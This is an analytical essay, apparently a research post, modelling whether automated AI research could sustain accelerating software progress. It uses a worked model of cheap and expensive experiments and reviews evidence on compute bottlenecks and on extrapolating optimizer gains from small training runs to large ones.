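| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Starting r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in factors of ten of training efficiency | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| αλ, the effect of more labour on the pace of progress | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The room for improvement is the most speculative of these. Davidson and Houlden estimate that learning as efficiently as a human brain would bring a gain of about four factors of ten (10,000-fold), with a range of two to six. They add another four to ten factors of ten for learning more efficiently than the brain does, for example from better data, and say that this involves a fair amount of guesswork.

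Davidson and Houlden forecast how much AI progress software alone could compress into a short period. A "year of progress" means a year of overall progress at the recent pace. They assume that software and computing power have contributed equally to that pace, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
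|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

The three-year forecast requires that progress not slow down much, but it doesn't require acceleration. An eightfold initial speed-up, if it lasts, gives eight years' worth of software progress in a year, or four years of overall progress. Three years of overall progress takes six years' worth of software progress, which is 24 doublings, since Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. At the median speed-up and αλ, with r held constant, these doublings take 9 months if r is 1, about 17 months if r is 0.8, and more than five years if r is 0.6. A moderate early fall in r would be enough to spread this progress over a few years, at a fairly ordinary pace.

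Davidson and Houlden tried two changes to the model. In one, AI systems must train each new generation from scratch, and as progress speeds up they use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. This barely changes the forecasts. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually before full automation. This raises the probability of ten years' progress in one year from 17% to 32%, presumably because this version starts with a higher r and more room for improvement. Neither change tests the assumption that r falls by equal steps, which Forethought says could easily be very wrong in either direction. Returns might stay near their current value until software is within a factor of ten of its limits, or they might drop much earlier, perhaps because many of the remaining gains require experiments too large for the available chips.

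### Where test cost would enter

| Model | What runs out | What can restart progress |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and Shetty | Improvements that current agents can find | Better agents, or people |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Gains from the component that AI improves | AI help with the other component |
| Forethought | Total room for better software | Nothing, once r is below 1 |

The apple-picking model assumes that progress depends only on thinking, and Cunningham and Shetty say that they leave out the chips needed for experiments. An idea's height on the tree therefore doesn't show how much compute it takes to test. A new network design like idea B may be easy for an agent to code but need a large training run to test. A subtle mathematical idea may be beyond any current agent but take five minutes to check on a small model.

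In practice the two may overlap. Cunningham and Shetty place most of the apples high on the tree for pre-training, the main phase of training a language model, partly because testing whether a change works at scale is expensive. METR also notes that researchers may need millions of dollars of computing to measure accurately how a pre-training method performs on the largest models, but it expects many improvements in later training and in running models to be cheap to verify.

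But the model would imply a different response if the limit were the cost of testing ideas rather than the agents' reach. A laboratory can turn to people when its agents run out of improvements within their reach, but people can't help once it runs out of ideas it can test cheaply, because they need the same chips. METR includes the total cost of experiments when it compares spending on people and agents, but doesn't separate ideas that need a small test from those that need a large one.

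The growth-spurt model comes closer, since AI could be improving one component and not the other because improvements to the first are easier to test. But the model's equations don't include how hard improvements are to test, and they assume the second component stays fixed. The model therefore can't show whether gains in the first component would eventually make the second easier to test. For instance, if training became ten times more efficient, a laboratory might be able to run ten times as many full-scale tests of new network designs on the same chips, and the stall might end.

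Forethought's model includes computing power for experiments, but every idea uses the same mixture of labour and computing. With α at 0.5, a hundred times as much labour on the same chips gives ten times as much research input, and more labour always helps. As in the Jones law, it makes no difference whether a laboratory has run out of ideas that take little computing to test, because r depends only on its starting value and how much of the room for improvement has been used. Since r can only fall, progress that has begun to slow never accelerates again.

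All three models also leave out how well researchers can predict a result without running the test. In the draft essay *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, Cunningham (2025) argues that this determines how much AI can speed up innovation. If each design's performance is independent of the others, more intelligence helps only in remembering what people have already tried, and progress depends on how many tests they can run. If only neighbouring designs perform similarly, a simple rule for extrapolating from nearby results does almost as well as a brilliant researcher. But if performance across designs has a deeper structure, someone who understands it can use past results to predict how very different designs will perform. In AI research, this would let automated researchers skip many of the expensive tests.

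## A worked model with cheap and expensive ideas

A small model with two stocks of ideas, one cheap to test and one expensive, shows the effect of test cost. Its form and numbers are illustrative, so the dates it produces are not forecasts.

Automated researchers supply unlimited free labour, but a fixed stock of chips limits how many tests they can run. The parallel-work exponent λ is 1, so running twice as many tests yields twice as many improvements.

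### One stock of cheap ideas

Suppose the cheap stock is 5, meaning that finding every idea in it would raise ln S by 5. That would multiply S by e^5, or about 148. The stock could consist of about 500 improvements of 1% each.

As researchers work through this stock, tests need less compute but succeed less often. The test-cost exponent γ determines how much the compute per test falls. At γ = 0.5, a fourfold rise in S halves the compute per test, so the same chips can run twice as many tests.

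The success rate is proportional to the share of improvements still to be found. If 3% of tests succeed at first, roughly the rate in Karpathy's experiment, 1.5% succeed once researchers have found half of them. The rate falls because more of the researchers' proposals are variants of changes they have already made. Cunningham and Shetty make the same assumption about apples.

Together these give the growth rate of S:

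g = g0 · S^γ · (L/5)

where L is the part of the stock that remains and g0 is the initial growth rate. The table uses γ = 0.5 and a g0 at which S doubles in 4 months. The doubling times show how long S would take to double at the pace of that moment.

| Month | S | Stock left (L) | Tests per month, relative to the start | r | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
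| 5 | 2.7 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 7.4 | 3 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 20 | 2 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 55 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 116 | 0.25 | 10.8 | 0.125 | 7.4 |

The values of r come from the difficulty exponent β. When the remaining stock, L, is 5, a 1% rise in S uses up 0.2% of it and lowers the success rate by 0.2%, so β is 0.2. When L is 1, the same rise uses up 1% of the stock, so β is 1. In general, β = 1/L.

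Under the Jones law with full automation, research input grows in step with S, and progress accelerates if λ is above β. Here research input is the number of tests, which grows only as S^γ, so with λ = 1 progress accelerates if γ is above β. The ratio γ/β therefore plays the part of r, and since β = 1/L,

r = γL

This falls in equal steps to zero as S rises, the pattern Davidson and Houlden assumed. The starting value of 2.5 is fairly high but not extreme. Tadepalli compares published estimates of r and finds central values between 0.8 and 4, although those estimates assume that research input grows in step with S.

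### A falling r and a falling pace

In the table, r starts falling with the first successful test, but progress keeps speeding up until r reaches 1, after about 12 months. After five months, r has dropped from 2.5 to 2, and the doubling time has shortened from 4 months to 3. By the time r reaches 1, researchers have used up 60% of the stock.

This is because r determines whether the pace is rising or falling, not how fast progress is. At month 16, S is still growing faster than it did at the start, although r is only 0.5 and progress is slowing. A record pace is therefore poor evidence that plenty of cheap ideas remain, and a falling r doesn't mean progress has begun to slow.

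The distinction also affects what counts as self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues apply the term to a single moment, and note that the acceleration need not last. Tadepalli requires the growth rate to keep rising no matter how large S becomes. No model with a finite stock of ideas can meet that condition, even if S rises 100,000-fold before reaching its limit. For a finite stock, the useful questions are how long the acceleration lasts and how high S rises.

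The shortcut for estimating r from historical growth rates fails here because neither rate is steady. Since the number of tests grows half as fast as S, the shortcut gives 2 at every date in the table, while the true ratio of λ to β falls from 5 to 0.25. A laboratory that applied the shortcut to its own records would see no sign of depletion.

### When testing moves to the expensive stock

We now add a stock of ideas that cost k times as much to test, with k = 20. We assume that they succeed as often as cheap ideas did at the start, that their successes are the same size, and that gains in S make their tests cheaper at the same rate.

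At first a laboratory has no reason to test the expensive ideas, because the same computing finds 20 times as many improvements among the cheap ones. This advantage disappears once the cheap stock falls to a twentieth of its original size. With the success rates used above, only 0.15% of cheap tests then succeed, compared with 3% of expensive tests. Since the laboratory can run 20 cheap tests for the money one expensive test takes, both options then yield the same expected number of improvements.

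This changeover comes at month 20, the last row of the table. Every test is then 10.8 times cheaper than at the start, but the ideas now worth testing cost 20 times as much to test as the cheap ones. The pace is therefore 10.8/20, or 54%, of its initial value, and S takes 7.4 months to double.

From then on the laboratory divides its computing so that both kinds of idea remain equally rewarding. If the expensive stock is 8, about 97% of the computing goes to expensive tests. Both stocks shrink in the same proportion and so behave like a single stock:

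g = (g0/k) · S^γ · (L/L_c)

Here L is the total left in both stocks, and L_c is its value at the changeover. The rule r = γL still holds, but L now includes the expensive ideas. With an expensive stock of 8, r jumps from 0.125 to 4.1 when the pace is lowest.

The jump occurs because the laboratory changes which stock of ideas it is searching. Just before the changeover, each further gain uses up a large part of the small stock of cheap ideas, so the success rate falls faster than cheaper tests can make up for. Afterwards, each gain uses up a much smaller part of the stock being searched, and cheaper tests more than make up for the fall in the success rate.

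### How the size of the expensive stock changes the outcome

If the expensive stock is only 1, the total left at the changeover is 1.25, enough to raise S another 3.5-fold. The new r is 0.625, so progress keeps slowing. The next doubling takes nine months, and S never doubles again after that, because two doublings would need a fourfold gain.

With an expensive stock of 8, progress accelerates again. The pace is below its initial level from about month 18 to month 34. It passes its earlier peak at about month 41 and peaks again at month 48, 28 months after the changeover. At this second peak, S has reached about 60,000 and is doubling every 1.35 months. The two stocks together limit S to about 440,000, less than half the millionfold gain at the low end of Forethought's range for how much software can still improve.

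The two cases are identical until month 20. Nine months later, the doubling time is about 12 months with the smaller stock of expensive ideas and about 5 months with the larger one.

The pace rises after the changeover only if r is above 1, which at γ = 0.5 requires the remaining cheap and expensive stocks to total more than 2. The cheap stock is 0.25 at that point, so the expensive stock must exceed 1.75, which is enough for about a sixfold gain. In general, the expensive stock must exceed 1/γ minus the cheap stock that remains at the changeover.

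A stock just above this line produces an acceleration too small to matter much. With a stock of expensive ideas of 3, for instance, the doubling time shortens from 7.4 months to 6.5 over the following year and then lengthens permanently. Progress regains its initial pace only if the stock is at least 4.9, a 130-fold gain. It exceeds its first peak only if the stock is above 6.6, about a 760-fold gain.

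### How the cost of expensive tests changes the timing

The table shows the effect of k. The cheap stock is 5, γ is 0.5 and the initial doubling time is 4 months in every row.

| Cost ratio k | Expensive stock | Changeover (month) | r before and after | Doubling time at changeover | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 11 | 1.25, 1.75 | 2.3 months | Acceleration continues; peak 4 months later at 1.9 months |
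| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.125, 0.625 | 7.4 months | Progress slows to the end |
| 20 | 3 | 20 | 0.125, 1.6 | 7.4 months | Weak acceleration; peak 12 months later at 6.5 months |
| 20 | 8 | 20 | 0.125, 4.1 | 7.4 months | Strong acceleration; peak 28 months later at 1.35 months |
| 1,000 | 1 | 30 | 0.0025, 0.50 | 27 years | Progress slows to the end |
| 1,000 | 8 | 30 | 0.0025, 4.0 | 27 years | Acceleration; peak 103 years later at 5.5 years |

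Raising k from 20 to 1,000 moves the dividing line only from 1.75 to just under 2, but it delays the second peak by a century because every test after the changeover is 50 times as expensive. Whether acceleration returns therefore depends on the size of the expensive stock, while k mostly affects the timing. With k at 1,000 and a large expensive stock, the model still predicts a second acceleration, but one that peaks beyond the lifetimes of the people running the laboratory at the changeover.

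At the other extreme, in the row with k = 2, the laboratory starts testing expensive ideas while r is still above 1, so progress does not slow between the two stocks. This happens whenever k is below 2.5, the starting value of r. A small stock of expensive ideas then prolongs the first acceleration instead of causing a second one.

### How γ changes both

The model is more sensitive to γ than to k. This table returns to k = 20.

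| γ | Starting r | Fastest doubling before changeover | Changeover (month) | Doubling time at changeover | Expensive stock needed for a second acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 months, at the start | 86 | 80 months | No stock is large enough |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 3.9 months | 39 | 24 months | 3.75 (43-fold) |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 months | 20 | 7.4 months | 1.75 (6-fold) |
| 1 | 5 | 11 days | 8 | 3 weeks | 0.75 (2-fold) |

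If γ is 0, better software doesn't reduce the computing each test needs. The number of tests per month stays the same while their success rate falls, so progress slows from the start. By the changeover, the pace is a twentieth of what it was initially. Epoch AI warned that software progress might do little to reduce the computing that experiments need, in which case its own estimates of r would overstate the case for runaway progress.

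At γ = 1, the cheap stock lasts only eight months, but the pause that follows is barely noticeable. Even at the changeover, S is growing almost six times as fast as it did at the start. An expensive stock of 1, which leads to a permanent slowdown at γ = 0.5, is now enough for a very slight second acceleration.

While the laboratory tests only cheap ideas, lowering λ has the same effect as lowering γ, because only their product affects how fast progress responds to S. If both are 0.5, progress through the cheap stock follows the same path as in the row for γ = 0.25. The move to expensive tests slows progress less, though, because with λ at 0.5, running a twentieth as many tests cuts the pace by a factor of only about 4.5.

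The table also assumes that γ is the same for both stocks, but it could be different for expensive tests. Forethought points out that the most important experiments use about as much computing as training a leading model, and that growth in computing has not let laboratories run more of them because leading models have grown too. Suppose gains in S reduce the cost of cheap tests at γ = 0.5 but never reduce the cost of expensive ones. The first year is then almost unchanged. The changeover comes at month 26, S takes 80 months to double, and acceleration does not return, however large the expensive stock is. A year of rapid progress on small experiments would therefore not show that large ones will become feasible.

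### What if there is no sharp divide?

Real test costs don't fall into two classes, and the pause depends heavily on the gap between them. Suppose half of an expensive stock of 8 costs only about 4.5 times as much to test as a cheap idea, while the other half still costs 20 times as much. The laboratory then moves to the ideas of intermediate cost while S is still doubling every 2.6 months, and progress soon speeds up again. That is the longest doubling time after the first peak, compared with 7.4 months when the whole stock costs 20 times as much.

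There would be no pause if ideas were spread perfectly smoothly across the range of resources needed to test them. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* considers a research field whose problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with similar numbers of problems at each order. If harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable, each doubling of total effort yields about the same benefit. This holds approximately whether researchers choose the best problems first, take the easiest first, or work on all of them at once. In one example, 100 equally valuable problems each take 5% more effort than the last. By this rule, raising total effort from 200 to 1,000 units should cut the return on further effort to a fifth of its earlier level. If researchers work on all the problems at once, it falls to about a quarter.

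Applying this rule to test costs gives a constant β, which leads back to the Jones law. Suppose every tenfold band of test costs contains improvements of the same total value. Once the laboratory has worked through one band, the tests in the next cost ten times as much. If γ is 0.5, a hundredfold rise in S exactly offsets this increase. Progress therefore accelerates if the improvements in each band raise S more than a hundredfold and slows if they raise it less, with no pause in between.

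Progress can thus stall and then accelerate a second time only if there are few good ideas in some range of test costs and many more above it. Scale-dependent improvements like the transformer might create such a gap, since some of the most valuable ideas may also be among the most expensive to test. Cotton-Barratt's rule assumes that value and difficulty are not related in this way.

### Unequal gains and overlapping ideas

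The model treats all improvements as equal in size, but in practice they differ widely. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, a new optimiser called Muon cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9 in October 2024, a gain of 0.23 in natural logarithms. Cunningham and Shetty compare this with two later contributions from AI systems, which saved about 1.2% and 0.9%. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates the gain from each improvement in small models by removing one change at a time, and describes the gains as mostly small and skewed in size.

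If researchers can't tell in advance which ideas are large, the average path is the same but the dates are less predictable. At the changeover, the remaining cheap stock of 0.25 could be 25 improvements of 1% or a single large one, like Muon. In the second case, the pause could begin months earlier or later, depending on when someone finds it.

Researchers will find the large improvements first if they can tell which ideas will produce them, or if large effects are easier to notice. The remaining improvements are then both rarer and smaller. Suppose the expected gain from a test is proportional to the square of the share of improvements left. The starting r is then 1.25 instead of 2.5, and the doubling time never gets below 3.8 months before the changeover, when it reaches 11.5 months. Acceleration returns only if the expensive stock is above 2.9, an 18-fold gain. In that case, the original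 assumption overstates both the first acceleration and the chance of a second.

The model also treats ideas as independent, so their gains multiply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* multiplies its separate estimates for small models, and Karpathy reported that the changes his agent found added up. But two data filters may remove the same bad text, and a better optimiser may fix a problem that another change was meant to solve. If such overlaps cut the stock of cheap ideas from 5 to 4, the fastest doubling before the changeover takes 2.9 months instead of 2.2, and the doubling time at the changeover rises from 7.4 months to 12, but the dividing line hardly moves.

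Ideas can also lead to other ideas, in which case the stocks aren't fixed. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in 7.2 million computer science papers. It counted each noun that appeared in enough abstracts as an idea, and fitted a curve with an upper limit to the number of ideas in use. The limit rose after each major breakthrough in AI, but the number of ideas in use then fell below it, more sharply after the transformer than after the breakthrough in image recognition five years earlier. This suggests that a breakthrough can enlarge a stock without ending depletion. However, nouns in abstracts are a very indirect measure of efficiency gains, and the data since 2022 cover too few years to show whether language models have continued the pattern.

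### Labour, waiting time and chips

Treating labour as free makes little difference for ideas like the data filters of idea A, where computing makes up almost the whole cost once labour is cheap. It matters more for very small tests, where running the automated researcher may take more computing than running the experiment. Tadepalli's model instead counts the chips that run automated researchers and leaves out those used for experiments. A full model would have to divide one stock of chips between researchers and experiments.

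The model also ignores the time a test takes, and so gives absurd results when progress is fast. With k = 2 and an expensive stock of 8, S eventually doubles every five days. A large training run takes longer than that, so in the model researchers move on to the next generation of tests before they could have learned from the last one. Including waiting time would flatten the highest peaks but barely change the pauses, when S takes many months to double.

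The assumption of fixed hardware affects the dates most. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the laboratory's chip supply grew at that rate, the changeover for k = 20 would come after 11 months instead of 20, with S doubling every 2.5 months. For k = 1,000 and an expensive stock of 8, S would reach 60,000 in about four years instead of 105.

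More chips speed up progress without adding any ideas, so r is still γ times the stock of ideas left. If the stock of expensive ideas is 1, more chips bring S to its limit sooner but don't raise that limit. They can also hide depletion, because progress can keep speeding up for a time after r has fallen below 1.

The initial doubling time only sets the scale of the dates. A doubling time of four months is an eightfold gain a year. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that include a threefold gain a year for pre-training and tenfold for all methods together. Starting from a threefold gain would make every interval in the fixed-hardware model about 1.9 times as long, but would not change which stocks lead to a second acceleration.

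## What adds to the stock of cheaply testable ideas

In the worked model, the stock of cheaply testable ideas can only shrink, but a real laboratory might add to it. Better software could make the same test cheaper, small runs could become better predictors of large ones, stronger models could find ideas that earlier ones missed, and a new method could open an area where nobody has yet run the cheap tests. Some of these changes would help for as long as software keeps improving, and others would help only once.

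### How large a test has to be

The test-cost exponent γ, which describes how much less computing a test needs as S rises, depends on how large the test has to be. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed stock of chips and S rises a hundredfold. Its largest training run still uses the same amount of computing, but it produces a model that would have needed 100 times as much computing before S rose.

Suppose a researcher wants to test a new data filter. If a model of some fixed capability is enough to show whether the filter works, training that model now takes a hundredth of the computing it once did. The computing needed for the test has fallen in proportion to S, so γ is 1. But if the filter has to be tested in a run that uses 1% of the computing of the largest one, the test takes as much computing as it did before, so γ is 0.

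In intermediate cases, the test model has to become more capable over time, but more slowly than the laboratory's best model. Suppose the best model grows a hundredfold and the test model tenfold, measured by the computing each would have needed at the start. The test then needs a tenth of the computing it did originally, and γ is 0.5. In general, if the test model has to grow as S^q, then γ = 1 − q.

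The NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest that produced the Muon optimizer, has a γ of about 1. Contestants test an idea by training one small model to a fixed standard. The blogger varunneal reports that the record time has fallen from 45 minutes to about 2.2, so a test now takes about a twentieth as long. However, these tests only show what helps a small model.

A laboratory could also choose to stop trying to make its best model more capable and aim only to train and run equally capable models more cheaply. Tests close to the size of its largest run would then get cheaper as S rose. The laboratory would gain more automated researchers, but not better ones.

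### Evidence from laboratories' budgets

The closest thing to evidence on γ comes from how AI companies have divided their spending between staff and computing. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how easily labour can replace computing in AI research. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

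Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more computing per worker. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plentiful labour can make up for scarce computing. When it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of computing caps research input however much labour the company adds.

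Whitfill and Wu used the same production function, a formula for how inputs combine, in two versions:

F = [a·X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a)·H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research input, H is labour and a is a weight. In one version, X is the computing power used for research. In the other, X is the number of experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, which is research computing power divided by training computing power.

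| What labour combines with | σ | Standard error | Standard error allowing for errors in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | 2.58 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, no amount of labour can replace an experiment.

The two versions give opposite results because computing became much cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of computing falls to a tenth, wages stay the same, and a company responds by using 100 times as much computing per researcher. A tenfold fall in price has led to a hundredfold rise in quantity, so σ is 2. Now suppose that the company's largest training run has also grown a hundredfold. Each near-frontier experiment then costs ten times as much, but the company runs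 as many per researcher as before, so σ is 0.

When σ is above 1, full automation leads to acceleration under the usual condition that r is above 1. When σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu find that progress accelerates without limit only if improvements get easier to find as S rises, which means the difficulty exponent β is below zero. They consider this fairly implausible because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

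But that result assumes γ is 0. In the second version, an efficiency gain gets more out of the computing used for research, but also makes near-frontier experiments larger by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. If each test took less computing as S rose, the ceiling on research input would rise too. Progress would then accelerate if λγ were above β, which is the condition from the worked model. So progress could accelerate even if labour and experiments are strong complements.

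The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had one press report of how OpenAI split its computing in 2024, and from it they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, when they calculated computing prices differently, and the lower figure implies that the inputs are complements. Better algorithms also make research computing go further, so its effective price has fallen faster than hardware prices have, which is a good reason to expect a lower figure.

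Chan and colleagues draw on this study but think it is unclear whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. They call for more data from the companies.

### Davidson's reply to the compute objection

Before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates, Epoch AI had raised a similar objection using figures from manufacturing. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. He writes the same production function with equal weights and with ρ in place of (σ − 1)/σ:

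Y = [0.5·K^ρ + 0.5·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing and L is labour, and all three start at 1. If ρ is −0.2 (a σ of about 0.83) and K stays at 1, then as labour grows without limit, L^(−0.2) shrinks to zero and Y approaches 0.5^(−5) = 2^5 = 32. Progress could never be more than 32 times faster than today, no matter how many automated researchers there were or how clever they were.

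The table shows how the pace approaches the cap for three values of ρ.

| Labour, relative to today | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | no cap | 32 | 5.7 |

Epoch's example, an estimate for US manufacturing, corresponds to the last column. Davidson understands that estimates from across the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies caps between about 2 and 100.

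Davidson doubts that these figures apply to AI research. Economists typically estimate them where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas automation could raise it by many factors of ten. The figures also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best at the company. Estimates over longer periods tend to give values of ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to make better use of whatever is plentiful. A factory may need years to reorganise, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems might need only days or weeks.

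After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, Davidson finds a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, and expects the cap to make a big difference only once labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests it would matter earlier, because at a thousand times today's labour, the pace with ρ at −0.2 is already only a third of the pace with ρ at 0. After allowing for compute bottlenecks, Davidson puts the chance that software alone raises effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year at 10% to 40%.

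His most important argument for γ is that research needs experiments, and computing is only a means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. With unlimited labour, twice as many experiments allow twice the pace, so the cap also rises, to 32·S^γ. At γ = 0.5, a hundredfold rise in S lifts the cap from 32 to 320.

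Davidson gives two replies to the possible objection that only near-frontier experiments count and that their number stays the same. First, laboratories might learn to extrapolate from runs that use ever smaller fractions of their computing. Second, over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should already have slowed, but he sees no slowdown.

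The historical argument is good evidence against a strict bottleneck but weaker evidence against a partial one, because the number of researchers also grew quickly, and their extra work could have made up for some of the missing experiments. With hardware fixed and labour already plentiful, only better extrapolation would make up for missing experiments.

### From small runs to large ones

Whitfill and Wu model extrapolation as a factor x that multiplies the number of near-frontier experiments. If a run a thousandth of the full size accurately predicts the full-scale result, x is 1,000. They point out that a fixed x doesn't affect whether progress accelerates. It has an effect only if it keeps growing. For example, if x rises tenfold with every hundredfold rise in S, the compute needed per test falls at γ = 0.5, even though the tests have to predict results for ever more capable models.

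Muon, the best-known success, came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, which uses a model with about 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Chinese developers then used Muon or a variant to train the large language models Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as the speedrun model.

This shows that Muon works at full scale, but not how much of its original advantage it keeps. Several groups have measured that by comparing Muon with AdamW, long the standard optimizer, at different model sizes.

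The most discouraging results come from *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), which compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimizer separately. Many of the alternatives' inventors had claimed to double training speed, but much of that gain came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing a single setting in a widely copied recipe could double AdamW's own speed. After careful tuning, no alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Muon trained the smallest models up to 1.4 times as fast, but was only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters, where it no longer led to better benchmark scores. A curve fitted to these results predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

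Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, offer a different explanation for such declines. The best settings change with model size, and searching for them in a very large model takes too much compute. They worked out rules for scaling two of these settings: the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and weight decay, which pulls the parameters back towards zero. With the right rules, Muon and two related optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared when the rules were wrong.

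Small mistakes matter because loss, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls very slowly as computing increases. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in computing.

Wen and colleagues fitted a formula to the best settings for 12 combinations of model size and training data, then used it to choose settings for their 1.2-billion-parameter models. A full search at that size improved the loss by no more than 0.003, equivalent to about 2% of the computing under Qiu and colleagues' conversion. Extrapolating from small runs therefore worked impressively well. But they did this check only for AdamW, not for Muon, so badly chosen settings could still explain some of Muon's decline.

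Later results fit a steady decline less well. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) reports that Muon's loss was lower than AdamW's by 0.057 at 124 million parameters, 0.042 at 350 million and 0.041 at 760 million. Each loss has an uncertainty of up to about 0.01, so even the drop in Muon's advantage between the two smallest models could be noise. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon and SOAP, a related optimizer, consistently beat AdamW in models with several billion parameters trained on trillions of words or word fragments. This is hard to reconcile with the prediction for 7 billion parameters. However, that prediction assumed much less training data per parameter, and Wen and colleagues themselves found that the advantage of such optimizers grows with the amount of data.

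Small runs can also understate a gain. *NorMuon* (2025) describes a refinement of Muon. To match it, the original Muon needed 6% more training steps at 124 million parameters and 15% more at 350 million. A laboratory that judged ideas by their effect on the smaller model would have ranked this one too low.

A gain that shrinks from 1.4-fold to 1.1-fold keeps only 28% of its size in logarithms. The worked model's stock of cheaply testable ideas is 5 in natural-log units, enough to make large training runs 148 times as efficient. If the gain from every idea shrank this much, using up the stock would make those runs only about 4 times as efficient. If Qiu and colleagues are right that the shrinkage comes mainly from poor settings, most of the 148-fold gain is still available.

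Small-scale tests can also mislead for reasons other than model size. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse before the end of a training run, so stopping tests early to save computing is risky. The ranking also depends on the amount of data. Muon did best when models trained on relatively little text, but SOAP overtook it in some models once they had eight times as much. Some problems appear only under large-scale training conditions. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* reports that SOAP became unstable when each training step processed a very large batch of text, and proposes changes that fix this.

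Optimizers may be easier to judge from small tests than network designs are. Wen and colleagues found that different optimizers generalise in much the same way, so a lower loss on the training text goes with a lower loss on new text. Earlier work had found large differences in how network designs generalise. Some designs, like the transformer, also have an advantage that grows with scale, which small tests understate.

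Researchers can develop better extrapolation methods on small models, and each one makes many later tests more informative. Rules like Qiu and colleagues' make some expensive-to-test ideas cheaply testable, or at least narrow the gap in compute between the two kinds. In the worked model, the pause disappeared when expensive-to-test ideas needed only twice as much compute to test as cheaply testable ones, instead of 20 times as much. But Qiu and colleagues tested their rules over a sevenfold range of model sizes, and the jump from the speedrun to Kimi K2 was about a thousand times larger than that. A lasting increase in γ would require x to grow steadily as software improves, and nobody has shown that it does.

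### Ideas that earlier models missed

A stronger model may be better at predicting which known ideas will work, or it may generate ideas that nobody has proposed, and these two benefits are easy to confuse.

According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems sometimes beat human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed and which next steps are worth taking. If this doubled the success rate in the worked model from 3% of tests to 6%, progress would be twice as fast at every value of S. The laboratory would find the same ideas and run out of them sooner. It would reach the point where r falls to 1 after about 6 months instead of 12, but S would still be 20 at that point.

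Better judgement helps more if it keeps improving. If the success rate also rose in proportion to S^0.2, the effect would be the same as adding 0.2 to γ. Judgement is also most useful where tests cost the most. A laboratory might not screen ideas that take five minutes to test, but it would screen those that need a large training run. If screening doubled the success rate of expensive tests only, the effective cost of testing an expensive idea would fall from 20 times that of a cheap one to 10 times.

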